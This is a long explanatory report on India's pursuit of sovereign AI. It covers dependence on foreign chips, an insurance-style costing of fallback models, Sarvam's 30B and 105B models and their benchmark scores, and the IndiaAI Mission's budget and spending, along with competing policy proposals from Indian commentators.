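The most common objection is that Indian models run on foreign chips. Kiran Gajendra, a network and security architect, raises it in ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026). India can't manufacture the Nvidia chips that Sarvam trained on. Three foreign companies make the memory for such chips, two American ones supply the design software, and a Dutch company makes the machines that etch them. Gajendra concludes that sovereignty at any layer is "meaningless if the layer beneath it can be withdrawn."

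This is too strong, because a supplier can withdraw a service much faster than it can take back a chip. Anthropic could switch Fable off within 90 minutes because the model ran on computers it controlled. Nvidia doesn't operate the GPUs in an Indian-owned data centre, so a model running on them would still answer farmers' questions in Odia if the United States banned new sales to India.

A chip ban would do its damage gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that India had 4,000 GPUs running a service, that 5 per cent broke down each year and that it couldn't replace any. After three years, about 3,430 would still work. Meanwhile, demand would grow, chips elsewhere would improve, and Indian engineers would find it increasingly hard to train a competitive new model. The ban would therefore hurt Raghavan's plan to catch up long before it stopped a voice service. India would also have some years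 to buy other chips, adopt smaller models or negotiate.

That protection has limits. If an Indian company rents GPUs in another country, it could lose them as quickly as it lost Fable. A chip supplier could also refuse repairs and software updates, or a future chip might come with a remote off switch. These risks are reasons to own the hardware and keep spares, but they don't favour an Indian model over a Chinese open-weight model running on the same machines, or the reverse.

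Gajendra accepts much of this. He thinks running models at home on imported chips is far more achievable than building everything, and may matter more for a country's daily needs. He recommends diversifying where there are many suppliers, as with models and clouds, and building at home where there is a monopoly. This helps little with the most advanced chips, since he also says India would lose a race to manufacture them. India's main option for now is to stockpile those chips.

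### When is a fallback worth paying for?

An organisation can treat a fallback as insurance and compare its price with the loss it would prevent. Nobody knows how often cut-offs will happen, so all the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a bank's customer service runs on an American model:

1. The bank expects a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off in any year.
2. The cut-off would last 18 days, as Fable's did.
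3. Each day would cost the bank ₹1 crore in overtime and lost business.
4. Its expected loss is therefore 0.05 × 18 × ₹1 crore, or ₹0.9 crore a year.

The bank can add the price of each protection to the loss that would remain. In this example, a second foreign supplier prevents only half the loss, because some cut-offs would affect both suppliers.

| Protection | Cost per year (₹ crore) | Share of loss prevented | Remaining expected loss (₹ crore) | Total (₹ crore) |
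|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Indian model | 0.50 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Second foreign supplier | 0.05 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Open-weight model in India | 0.20 | 70% | 0.27 | 0.47 |

If the only choice were between an Indian model and nothing, the bank should pay for the Indian model as long as the chance of a cut-off was above about 3.5 per cent a year, or about one cut-off every 29 years.

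If the bank can use the open-weight model, the Indian model is no longer worth the extra money. It costs ₹0.3 crore more than the open-weight model and prevents only another ₹0.09 crore of expected loss. The bank would have to expect a cut-off about every six years to justify the difference. A longer cut-off needn't change this if it is also less likely, since a 1 per cent chance of losing the service for 90 days gives the same expected loss of ₹0.9 crore.

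The Indian model does better if the service has to work in Odia and the cut-off covers every foreign supplier. If the open-weight model then prevents only 20 per cent of the loss because it handles Odia badly, and the second supplier prevents none, their totals rise to ₹0.92 crore and ₹0.95 crore respectively. Both are worse than doing nothing, while the Indian model's total stays at ₹0.68 crore.

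A government that paid the extra cost of the Indian model for 1,000 such banks would spend ₹300 crore a year to avoid ₹90 crore of expected loss. It might still do so to support Indian languages or train engineers, but protection against cut-offs alone wouldn't justify the spending. This calculation leaves out the risk that all 1,000 banks could lose their service at once, which could do more harm than 1,000 separate failures. A cautious government might reasonably pay extra to prevent that.

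The open-weight option also depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their models. If they stopped, the bank could still run its copy, but it would slowly fall behind what customers expected. In this example, the Indian model becomes the better buy once the open-weight model prevents less than about 47 per cent of the loss.

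## What has Sarvam built, and how far is it from the strongest models?

Sarvam's largest published model, Sarvam 105B, is cheap to run and good at a few kinds of work, but at release it was more than a year behind the strongest models. A farmer calling an advice line may never notice the gap, but a programmer probably would within minutes. Sarvam plans to narrow it with a model about ten times as large, and meanwhile it has started selling access to stronger models from China.

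### How Sarvam 30B and 105B work

Sarvam announced both models at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and published their parameters soon afterwards. The models have about 32 billion and 106 billion parameters, which their names round. Sarvam built the smaller one for its telephone agents, which have to reply quickly, and the larger one for Indus, its AI assistant.

Both models have a design known as a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, the "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The larger model handles a token as follows, according to its model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*:

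1. A component called a router scores 128 experts for the token.
2. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores, and to one more that processes every token.
3. The model combines the nine results and passes them to the next layer, where another router chooses again.

Sarvam 105B therefore uses about 10.3 billion parameters for each token, roughly a tenth of its total, and Sarvam 30B uses 2.4 billion. The routers learn during training which experts to use, and nobody assigns the experts subjects such as farming or Odia.

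This design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Engineers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so 106 billion parameters take up about 212 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need at least three to run the model in that form.

Sarvam trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 16 trillion. The text included web pages, computer code, mathematics, specialist material, Indian languages and a good deal of synthetic data. The engineers then taught the models to follow instructions by showing them questions with good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted problems and received rewards for answers that passed a check. Sarvam concentrated on problems the model solved only some of the time, because a model learns little from problems it always or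 never gets right.

Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying Sarvam. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the company was also sharing some of its methods by releasing training recipes with its November update.

### What "trained from scratch" means

A model trained from scratch starts with random numbers as its parameters. At that point it can't distinguish a Hindi word from noise, and everything it learns comes from the data its developers choose.

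Sarvam built Sarvam-M, its main language model of 2025, by further training a model from the French company Mistral for Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Sarvam-M has the architecture of Mistral Small, according to NVIDIA (2025). Sarvam released it on 23 May 2025. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, called the launch embarrassing because people had downloaded the model only 23 times in two days. Sarvam has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its paid service. The model card for Sarvam 105B lists 19,440 downloads in a month.

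Sarvam trained the two newer models from scratch, though NVIDIA says its own engineers helped to build them. Sarvam also took practice questions from open datasets and used open-source models to filter out reinforcement-learning problems that were too easy or too hard. "From scratch" is still accurate because Sarvam chose the data, the tokeniser and the design.

### How much computing did the training take?

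There is a standard rule for estimating the arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For Sarvam's models, the rule gives:

- **Sarvam 105B:** 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations
- **Sarvam 30B:** 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ operations

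The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs and the small experiments that come before a large one, so Sarvam's real total was higher.

Each of the 4,096 subsidised H100s that Sarvam used can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though developers rarely get more than 40 per cent of that in training. The final run for Sarvam 105B would have taken about five days at 40 per cent, or ten at 20 per cent, so most of the effort probably went into deciding what to run and making it work.

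American companies no longer publish such figures for their best models, so outsiders have to estimate them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is nearly 700 times the figure for Sarvam 105B, and Grok 4 is no longer a leading model.

The gap with Chinese developers is probably much smaller. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Training it on 12 trillion tokens would have taken about five times as much computing as Sarvam's run. DeepSeek presumably used more tokens, but a well-funded company could manage even 15 or 20 times Sarvam's computing within a few months, whereas nobody in India is close to managing a 700-fold increase.

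### How Sarvam's own tests compare it with other models

Sarvam's model card compares Sarvam 105B with three open-weight models of similar size, all about six months older. GLM-4.5-Air comes from the Chinese company Z.AI, gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next from Alibaba. These are six of the 15 tests, with scores out of 100:

| Test | Task | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next |
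|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 49.5 | 21.3 | – | 38.0 |
| τ² Bench | Serve customers using software tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve short programming problems | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Writing Bench | Write various kinds of text | 80.5 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 |
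| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 60.9 |

Sarvam 105B did best at searching the web and serving customers, which suits a company that sells voice agents. It came last at writing and at fixing software. Sarvam's blog post on the models leaves out the writing test and gives Qwen3-Next 34.46 for fixing software. That score would move Sarvam from last place to third on the software test. Either one of the two figures for Qwen3-Next is a mistake, or they come from different set-ups.

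The post also compares Sarvam 105B with larger models from the first half of 2025. Sarvam 105B beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at competition mathematics, 88.3 to 70.5, but lost at fixing software, 45.0 to 66.6. Sarvam argues that this older generation is the useful comparison because the newest models were built with far larger computing clusters and budgets. That's a fair way to judge the engineers, but a customer choosing a model in 2026 has no reason to care how much its developer spent.

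### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of a range of tests into its Intelligence Index. It published the scores for Sarvam's models on 2 April in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) and those for the leading models four weeks later, apparently using the same version of the index.

| Model | Developer | Open-weight? | Score in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
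| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | No | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | No | 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Yes | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Yes | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Yes | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | Yes | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.AI | Yes | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | Yes | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam | Yes | 12 |
| Sarvam-M | Sarvam | Yes | 8 |

In Sarvam's own comparison, Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of the 15 tests, but in Artificial Analysis's comparison it finished five points behind. The two sets of tests overlap only partly, and Artificial Analysis gives more weight to recent tests. On TerminalBench Hard, where a model must complete difficult programming jobs by typing commands, Sarvam 105B scored 1.5 per cent, compared with 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air, 43 to 46 per cent for the best open-weight models and 61 per cent for GPT-5.5. An Indian software exporter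 that lost its American coding assistant would get almost no help with such jobs from Sarvam 105B.

For a farmer, the more worrying result is on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores nothing if it declines to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60, the score a model would get if it answered all of 100 questions and got 20 right. Kimi K2.6 scored +6 and GPT-5.5 scored +20. Artificial Analysis found that both Sarvam models guessed where others would decline. On a pesticide advice line, guessing is worse than declining to answer. Developers can reduce the danger by making the model look up answers in a trusted database, but they would have to test whether it does so.

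Artificial Analysis partly excuses the low overall scores because comparable models use more parameters per token, but gpt-oss-120B uses only about five billion by OpenAI's count and still scored 33. Sarvam did better on tasks that require using tools over several steps, beating GLM-4.5-Air 25 to 21. Most of the index's tests are in English, so Sarvam's abilities in Indian languages add little to its score.

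A year earlier, in spring 2025, the best open-weight model had scored 22 and the best model of any kind 35. Nilekani told the Raisina dinner that Sarvam had built what somebody else had built a year before, which by this measure slightly overstates Sarvam's position. The best models have improved since then, and Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when it launched in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

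Artificial Analysis has revised its index since then, so later scores can't be compared directly with these. On the July version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 61 points and Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model after K2.6, 57. LLMBase's *105B (high)*, which uses the same company's data, lists 6.2 for Sarvam 105B. That score probably comes from a revised index with harder tests, and doesn't mean the model got worse.

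### The November update

On 22 November 2026, Sarvam released new parameters for the same design as Sarvam-105B-1711. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that the average score on eight tests of conversation and tool use rose from 42.6 to 73.9. On the same tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 66.3, according to an X user quoted by Kanchwala.

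Sarvam ran these tests itself, and it warns in the model card that they aren't an audit of how the model performs in a bank or a call centre. Still, such a large gain from further training alone is plausible because the February version scored so low.

Sarvam now describes its model as "Flash-Lite" class, using Google's name for its small, cheap models. It is therefore competing to offer the best value for money on routine work, which is much the same market that Nilekani wants Indian developers to serve.

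Sarvam's price supports that approach. Its developer guide, also called *Sarvam-105B*, lists ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens until the end of 2026. The X user converted ₹25 to $0.15, but ₹25 is closer to $0.26. 葉 reports that $0.15 is a blended price for input and output. If the user's $0.85 figure for Google's model is blended in the same way, Sarvam charges less than a fifth as much. Sarvam's price may change in January 2027.

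The update also made the model easier to host. A compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 card, which has 96 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital or district office could run it on one machine. Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* reports that Sarvam has also used Sarvam 105B as the base for Prism, a model that makes decisions in 44 milliseconds. A company that sorts complaints or routes calls may care more about that speed than about a model's skill at graduate-level science.

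### Indian languages, speech and documents

Sarvam's strongest claims concern Indian languages. To test its February models, the company wrote 110 questions in English, 50 of them ordinary chat and the rest about science, mathematics and programming. It translated each into all 22 official languages, once in the native script and once in Latin letters, the way many Indians type on their phones, which made 4,840 versions. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B 89 per cent.

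The test covers small languages as well as Hindi, and Sarvam published the questions so that others can repeat it. But the questions were first written in English, so they may miss what people in Odisha would ask and how they would ask it. Gemini, an American model, judged the answers using reference answers from another American model, Claude Opus 4. Nobody knows how well Gemini judges fluency in Santali. A panel of native speakers would be much more convincing, though slower and more expensive.

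Sarvam's November figures are another reason for caution. The February model scored only 30.1 on the Indian-language measure the company used then, while the update scored 79.1. A model can beat its rivals in nine comparisons out of ten and still do badly on a different test of the same languages. The developer guide also lists only the ten most widely spoken Indian languages and English, while the model card mentions 22.

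The claims about speech and documents are broader, with less evidence to support them. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), reports that two Sarvam products outperform Gemini and ChatGPT on tests relevant to India: Sarvam Vision, which reads text from scanned documents, and Bulbul V3, which turns text into speech. Sarvam also has a speech-recognition model, Saaras v3. The Artificial Analysis scores cover only the text models.

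Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of words the system gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number the person said. If a farmer says ten words and the system mishears two, the rate is 20 per cent. A harmless error, such as mishearing "please", counts as much as mishearing the name of the crop, which ruins the answer however good the language model is. A system that is excellent in Hindi and Tamil can also have the best average across 22 languages while being useless in Manipuri. Sarvam's claim to lead would be most useful to a state government if it came with error rates for each language, from calls recorded on cheap phones in noisy places.

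Sarvam built its translation model by adapting Google's open-weight model Gemma 3. Sarvam-Translate, published in 2025, covers all 22 official languages. Sarvam used the same method for Sarvam-M, and it makes good sense for a narrow job like translation.

### How many tokens does a Hindi word need?

An efficient tokeniser saves money and time because customers pay by the token and a model produces its answer one token at a time. Suppose that two models charge ₹25 for a million output tokens and produce 100 tokens a second. One needs two tokens for a Hindi word and the other needs five. For an answer of 100 words, the difference is:

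| | Two tokens per word | Five tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 500 |
| Cost | 0.5 paise | 1.25 paise |
| Time to produce | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |

Fractions of a paisa sound trivial, but a phone call adds up. In a call with ten such answers, the model also has to read its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply. If that comes to 2,000 tokens each time, the input costs 20 paise at Sarvam's price of ₹10 a million, and the answers cost another 5. With the less efficient tokeniser, the total rises from 25 to about 62 paise. Nilekani's target is one rupee for the whole transaction, including the speech models and the phone line. (Sarvam charges only ₹0.25 a million for input that its system has recently processed, so the real cost could be much lower.)

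Five tokens per word was realistic for foreign models a few years ago. When Sarvam launched Sarvam-1, a small model, in 2024, it reported 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in the languages it covered and said existing multilingual models needed four to eight. But OpenAI had already introduced a better tokeniser with GPT-4o. It reported that a sample sentence now took 31 tokens in Hindi, down from 90, and 33 in Gujarati, down from 145, compared with 24 in English.

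With the same improvement, the five tokens in the example become about 1.7, and the foreign model's answer costs slightly less than the Indian model's. So for Hindi, Sarvam's tokeniser probably no longer has much advantage over the best foreign ones.

Sarvam AI reports that its tokeniser beats other open-source ones across the 22 official languages, by a particularly wide margin in Odia, Santali and Manipuri. The company also says that Sarvam 30B produces three to six times as many tokens per H100 as a comparable Qwen3 model, and that the advantage reaches ten times in Indian languages once the tokeniser is included. If the sixfold and tenfold figures describe similar conditions, the tokeniser contributes a factor of about 1.7 and better software a factor of six, so most of the advantage comes from engineering that Sarvam could also apply to another developer's model.

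### Token Factory and the trillion-parameter plan

Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that in July 2026 Sarvam announced a platform in India for running AI models, along with new voice tools. In November it followed with Token Factory, which offers mostly Chinese models. Developers reach all the models through a single interface, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). A programmer may need to change little more than the model's name in the request to switch from Sarvam 105B to DeepSeek.

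Critics suspected that public money was paying to run Chinese models. According to Kanchwala, Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, replied on X that Token Factory runs on GPUs that Sarvam had obtained without government support. Kumar also argued that many Indian companies need their data to stay in the country, and that global providers don't always respond as fast as these companies want. The service gives Sarvam's engineers practice in running imported hardware efficiently at scale, which Raghavan admitted India wasn't yet good at.

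It also makes Sarvam's own model compete directly with stronger ones. A bank can send the same thousand customer questions to Sarvam 105B and to DeepSeek, then compare the answers and the bills. If most customers choose DeepSeek, Sarvam will learn sooner than from any benchmark that its spending on training isn't yet paying off.

To address the quality gap, Sarvam plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. It announced the plan in July and said that it would charge a fifth of what global rivals do. By late November the model was still a plan. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sarvam had promised several other releases within two weeks, for vision, speech and small devices. The developer guide, which covers the November update, still calls Sarvam 105B the company's most capable model of its type.

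The training looks feasible. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. If Sarvam copied those proportions and trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run would take about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly eight times as many as Sarvam 105B needed. On 4,096 H100s, that would take about 41 days at 40 per cent of their capacity, or nearly three months at 20 per cent. Sarvam still has to secure the chips, and a fault that stops the run halfway would set it back weeks instead of days.

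Size won't be enough to match Kimi, though. Sarvam 105B is about as large as gpt-oss-120B but scored little more than half as much in April. The difference presumably comes from data, training methods and experience, which Sarvam can't buy along with the GPUs. If its figures are accurate, the November update suggests that Sarvam's engineers are getting better at the later stages of training. They will also have to match newer Kimi models, since Moonshot had replaced K2.6 with K3 by July, when Sarvam announced its plan.

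## What has the Indian government chosen, and what do others propose?

The Indian government talks about AI much as Nilekani does. In November 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government was "very focused on making India the application capital of the world", according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Yet its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, budgets far more for computing power and Indian models than for applications.

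### How official thinking changed

At the February 2026 summit, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry (MeitY) said many people had initially advised the government to use open-source models and focus on applications, which he called "fairly sound advice". But discussions with experts in India and abroad persuaded officials that India had to build some models itself, he said, according to NDTV's *No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"*.

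Krishnan gave two reasons for building Indian models. Existing models don't reflect all the data available in Indian languages, and India doesn't want "somebody else" to hold "the kill switch" as AI matures. He added that Indian models needn't be very large and could serve niche areas. At that point he agreed with Raghavan about control and with Nilekani about size.

The government committed money to Indian foundation models when the Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 (PMIndia, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*), two months before Nilekani advised staying out of the race. Officials took longer to decide how to spend the money. MeitY was still consulting on its strategy in December 2024 and invited proposals from model builders only in early 2025, according to a release from NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division.

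Krishnan later sounded more ambitious. On 12 June 2026 he launched Varya, a video model from the start-up Avataar.ai, and said India "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature", according to The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). The American order came hours later, so it can't have prompted the remark. Varya has 14 billion parameters and a single purpose, which makes it the kind of model he had described in February.

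### What the budget pays for

The Mission has ₹10,371.92 crore for five years. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, gives this split:

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
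| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safety | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Models officially get nearly three times as much money as applications, but the real gap is wider because model builders also get most of the compute money. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts their share of the compute subsidies at over 85 per cent. If that share held for the whole compute budget, models would get about ₹5,850 crore in total, or 8.5 times as much as applications.

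That ratio probably overstates how much the government favours models. Applications are usually cheaper to build than large models, and other public bodies pay for many of them, as Maharashtra does with MahaVISTAAR. The think tank also points out that all 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech concerned uses such as farming and accessibility, and that the Mission's models are partly meant to let citizens talk to public services. *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* (Shrivastava, 2026) calls this "application-led sovereignty". Officials seem to regard Indian models as a way to reach Nilekani's goal.

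By August 2026, the Mission's applications budget had also produced 62 prototypes and 20 deployed products, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Those numbers don't show how many people use the products or what they gain from them.

### Which model builders get support?

The government chose 12 model builders from more than 500 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau. Business Today lists the support planned for each, which totals ₹2,194 crore. Nearly half of it, ₹1,058.52 crore, is for BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay that has built a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages. Sarvam comes next with ₹246.72 crore, which the magazine calls the largest allocation, though it is the largest only among the companies. Three others get between ₹177 crore and ₹207 crore each, while GenLoop gets ₹2.61 crore.

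Sarvam's ₹247 crore is probably the full price of its computing, not the size of the subsidy. veda.ng, a site that checks claims about the Mission against parliamentary records, cites press reports that the government contributed ₹98.68 crore towards six months' use of 4,096 H100 GPUs. The arithmetic fits:

1. Running 4,096 GPUs day and night for six months takes about 17.9 million GPU-hours.
2. At that rate, ₹246.72 crore works out at about ₹138 an hour.
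3. The lowest bids to rent out an H100 under the Mission were ₹134.10 an hour by the month and ₹153 on demand, so ₹138 is close to the full price.
4. ₹98.68 crore is 40 per cent of the bill, which is the most the Mission said it would pay towards a user's costs.

A Press Information Bureau explainer from February 2026 gives a lower cap on the subsidy, 25 per cent, for start-ups that build models, which would make Sarvam's subsidy about ₹62 crore. Part of the support may also become a small government shareholding.

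Krishnan says the government funds BharatGen entirely, so the state may be spending more than ten times as much on this university-led consortium as on Sarvam, which gets most of the publicity. Even if the government pays only 40 per cent of the listed amounts for the other 11 builders, the total would be about ₹1,513 crore, more than twice the whole applications budget.

Krishnan said BharatGen's results were "comparable with the best in the business" when asked how it compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He was relying on benchmarks published by BharatGen's own developers. Given the project's ₹1,059 crore budget, Parliament could reasonably ask for independent tests.

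By August the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and eight for small language models. The IndiaAI Mission released two more models in early November, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), and the government launched Chariot-1 on 26 November (IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

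### How much of this has happened?

Officials usually measure the Mission's progress in GPUs. The Cabinet's target was 10,000, and by March 2026 the Mission had "onboarded" 38,231, available at about ₹65 an hour (Lokmat Times, 2026). In February, Vaishnaw promised to add another 20,000 within a week (Republic World, *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week*, 2026), but the figure usually cited in June was still just over 38,000.

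"Onboarded" means private cloud companies have agreed to rent the GPUs to approved users. The government mostly doesn't buy them. The ₹65 rate is for entry-level chips, and renting an H100 costs about twice as much.

Many of the GPUs seem to be idle. According to an Economic Times report that veda.ng cites, cloud companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. The official GPU-hours also look low. By August the government had approved 9.3 million hours for 237 projects, which would keep 38,231 GPUs busy for about ten days. Sarvam's six months of GPU use would take twice as many hours, so the official total presumably leaves out the largest model builders.

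The government has also been slow to spend the money. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's findings. The Mission spent ₹19.24 crore in its first year, 2024–25, and ₹256.86 crore in the first nine months of its second. The government had budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the second year but later cut this to ₹800 crore. For 2026–27, the ministry asked for ₹2,000 crore and got half. Even if the Mission spends everything now budgeted, it will have used less than 18 per cent of its five-year total by the end of its third year.

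Officials told the committee that they had needed time to set up institutions, consult and write guidelines. The subsidy's design also keeps spending down. The government pays its share only when somebody uses the GPUs, so a bigger budget wouldn't by itself raise spending.

### What changed after the American order

After the order of 12 June, the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and suggest how to fill them. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that this could lead to a wider IndiaAI Mission or a new programme, with more data centres in India. Outlook Business' *How India's ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* had already described a plan to roughly double the Mission's budget, mainly to fund GPUs and more model builders.

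The government does not seem to have expanded the Mission or started a new one by the end of November, when it was still launching models under the original programme. But on 15 July the Cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore (₹127,000 crore) for the next stage of its semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is 12 times the Mission's whole budget. A programme of that size takes more than a month to prepare, so the American order probably didn't cause it. In November Vaishnaw said that a plan for an Indian GPU was nearly ready.

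The government acted faster to protect its own systems. Besides testing critical code with substitutes for Mythos, Krishnan's ministry encouraged departments to spend at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, Gupta reports. Krishnan called the testing an in-house capability, but India had no frontier model of its own, so the substitutes were presumably foreign. The ministry had switched suppliers, as Nilekani would advise, but it was also speeding up work on Indian models, as Raghavan would recommend.

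Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, suggested that India ask Washington for the same treatment as US allies, or at least for clear rules on which partners qualify for access. Diplomacy would cost far less than training a frontier model, but India would still depend on Washington to keep to the rules.

### Would a much larger fund help?

Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys who now invests in technology, wants a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore a year. He also wants the state to guarantee ₹2 lakh crore of loans for cloud infrastructure, hardware and chips, according to The Next Web. The fund's annual budget would be 50 times the Mission's budget for 2026–27. The site says the fund would quadruple annual spending, but it seems to have compared one year of the fund with all five years of the Mission.

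The main argument for such a sum is that competitors spend far more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, while the whole Mission is worth about $1.2 billion. Pai's fund, at roughly $5 billion a year, wouldn't match Alphabet's spending, but it could pay for much larger models than Sarvam's.

The government would have trouble spending Pai's fund, though. In 2025 the Mission took nine months to spend ₹257 crore, and Pai's fund would have to spend that much every two days. A research fund that covers AI and other technologies had a similar problem. The government budgeted ₹20,000 crore for it in 2025–26 and later cut the estimate to ₹3,000 crore.

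Loan guarantees avoid part of this difficulty, since banks would do the lending and the state would pay only if borrowers defaulted. But if 5 per cent of the ₹2 lakh crore went unpaid, the cost would be ₹10,000 crore, almost as much as the entire Mission. GPUs are also poor security for a loan because they lose value quickly.

### Open models, local data and public code

Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, instead concluded from the shutdown that India should use small and open-source models, including Chinese ones, so that it doesn't depend on American systems that Washington can switch off. Indian companies could start with models they can download today.

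However, Vembu also said that "globalization is dead", and if he's right, it's risky to assume that Chinese companies will keep sharing their work with India. In *What Silicon Valley's Open-Weight AI Push Means for India*, the business journalist R. Sridharan (2026) recommends using open-weight models now while continuing to build Indian ones. He worries that easy downloads will leave India permanently dependent on technology that others own, as cheap foreign software did.

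Sridharan also shows that open-weight models don't have to come from China. In August 2026 Meta released one called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish a larger one. He says American open-weight models cost little more to use than Chinese ones. Under his proposal, an Indian bank would run anything involving customers' accounts on an American open-weight model in its own data centre. An Indian model such as Sarvam's would answer routine questions in Hindi or Tamil, and the bank would pay for Claude or GPT only for the hardest work, such as drafting a reply in a complicated dispute.

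The Takshashila Institution also favours open models but is more interested in what people build with them. In its example, a farmer photographs a damaged plant and asks what to do. A specialised model trained on local crops and pests identifies the problem, and a small language model explains the remedy in her language. The local data is scarce, and researchers would have to collect it with farmers. The government could then help such applications spread by buying them.

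The think tank also suggests a "public money, public code" rule, under which any Indian developer could build on models and software that the government funds. But developers also need to be able to find the models and run them easily. AIKosh, the Mission's library of datasets and models, had only 26,000 downloads by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, while Sarvam 105B alone has had more than 19,000 in a month.

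Takshashila's plan is weakest on the most powerful models. Takshashila expects a few companies to dominate these models and would accept a market in which companies from several countries compete, even if none were Indian. That would suit the farmer with the damaged plant, but India's cyber-defence teams would need foreign permission to use the most powerful models.

Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, would put even more emphasis on data. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, while the last speakers of some languages are dying and the web is filling with machine-written text. He would keep the existing subsidies but spend any additional money on recording speech and digitising court records, farm advice and old radio tapes.

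This would be affordable, because the Mission's whole dataset budget is smaller than Sarvam's computing bill. His argument about prices is less helpful to anyone trying to catch up with the frontier, because the best models keep using more computing even as each unit gets cheaper.

### Does India have to choose?

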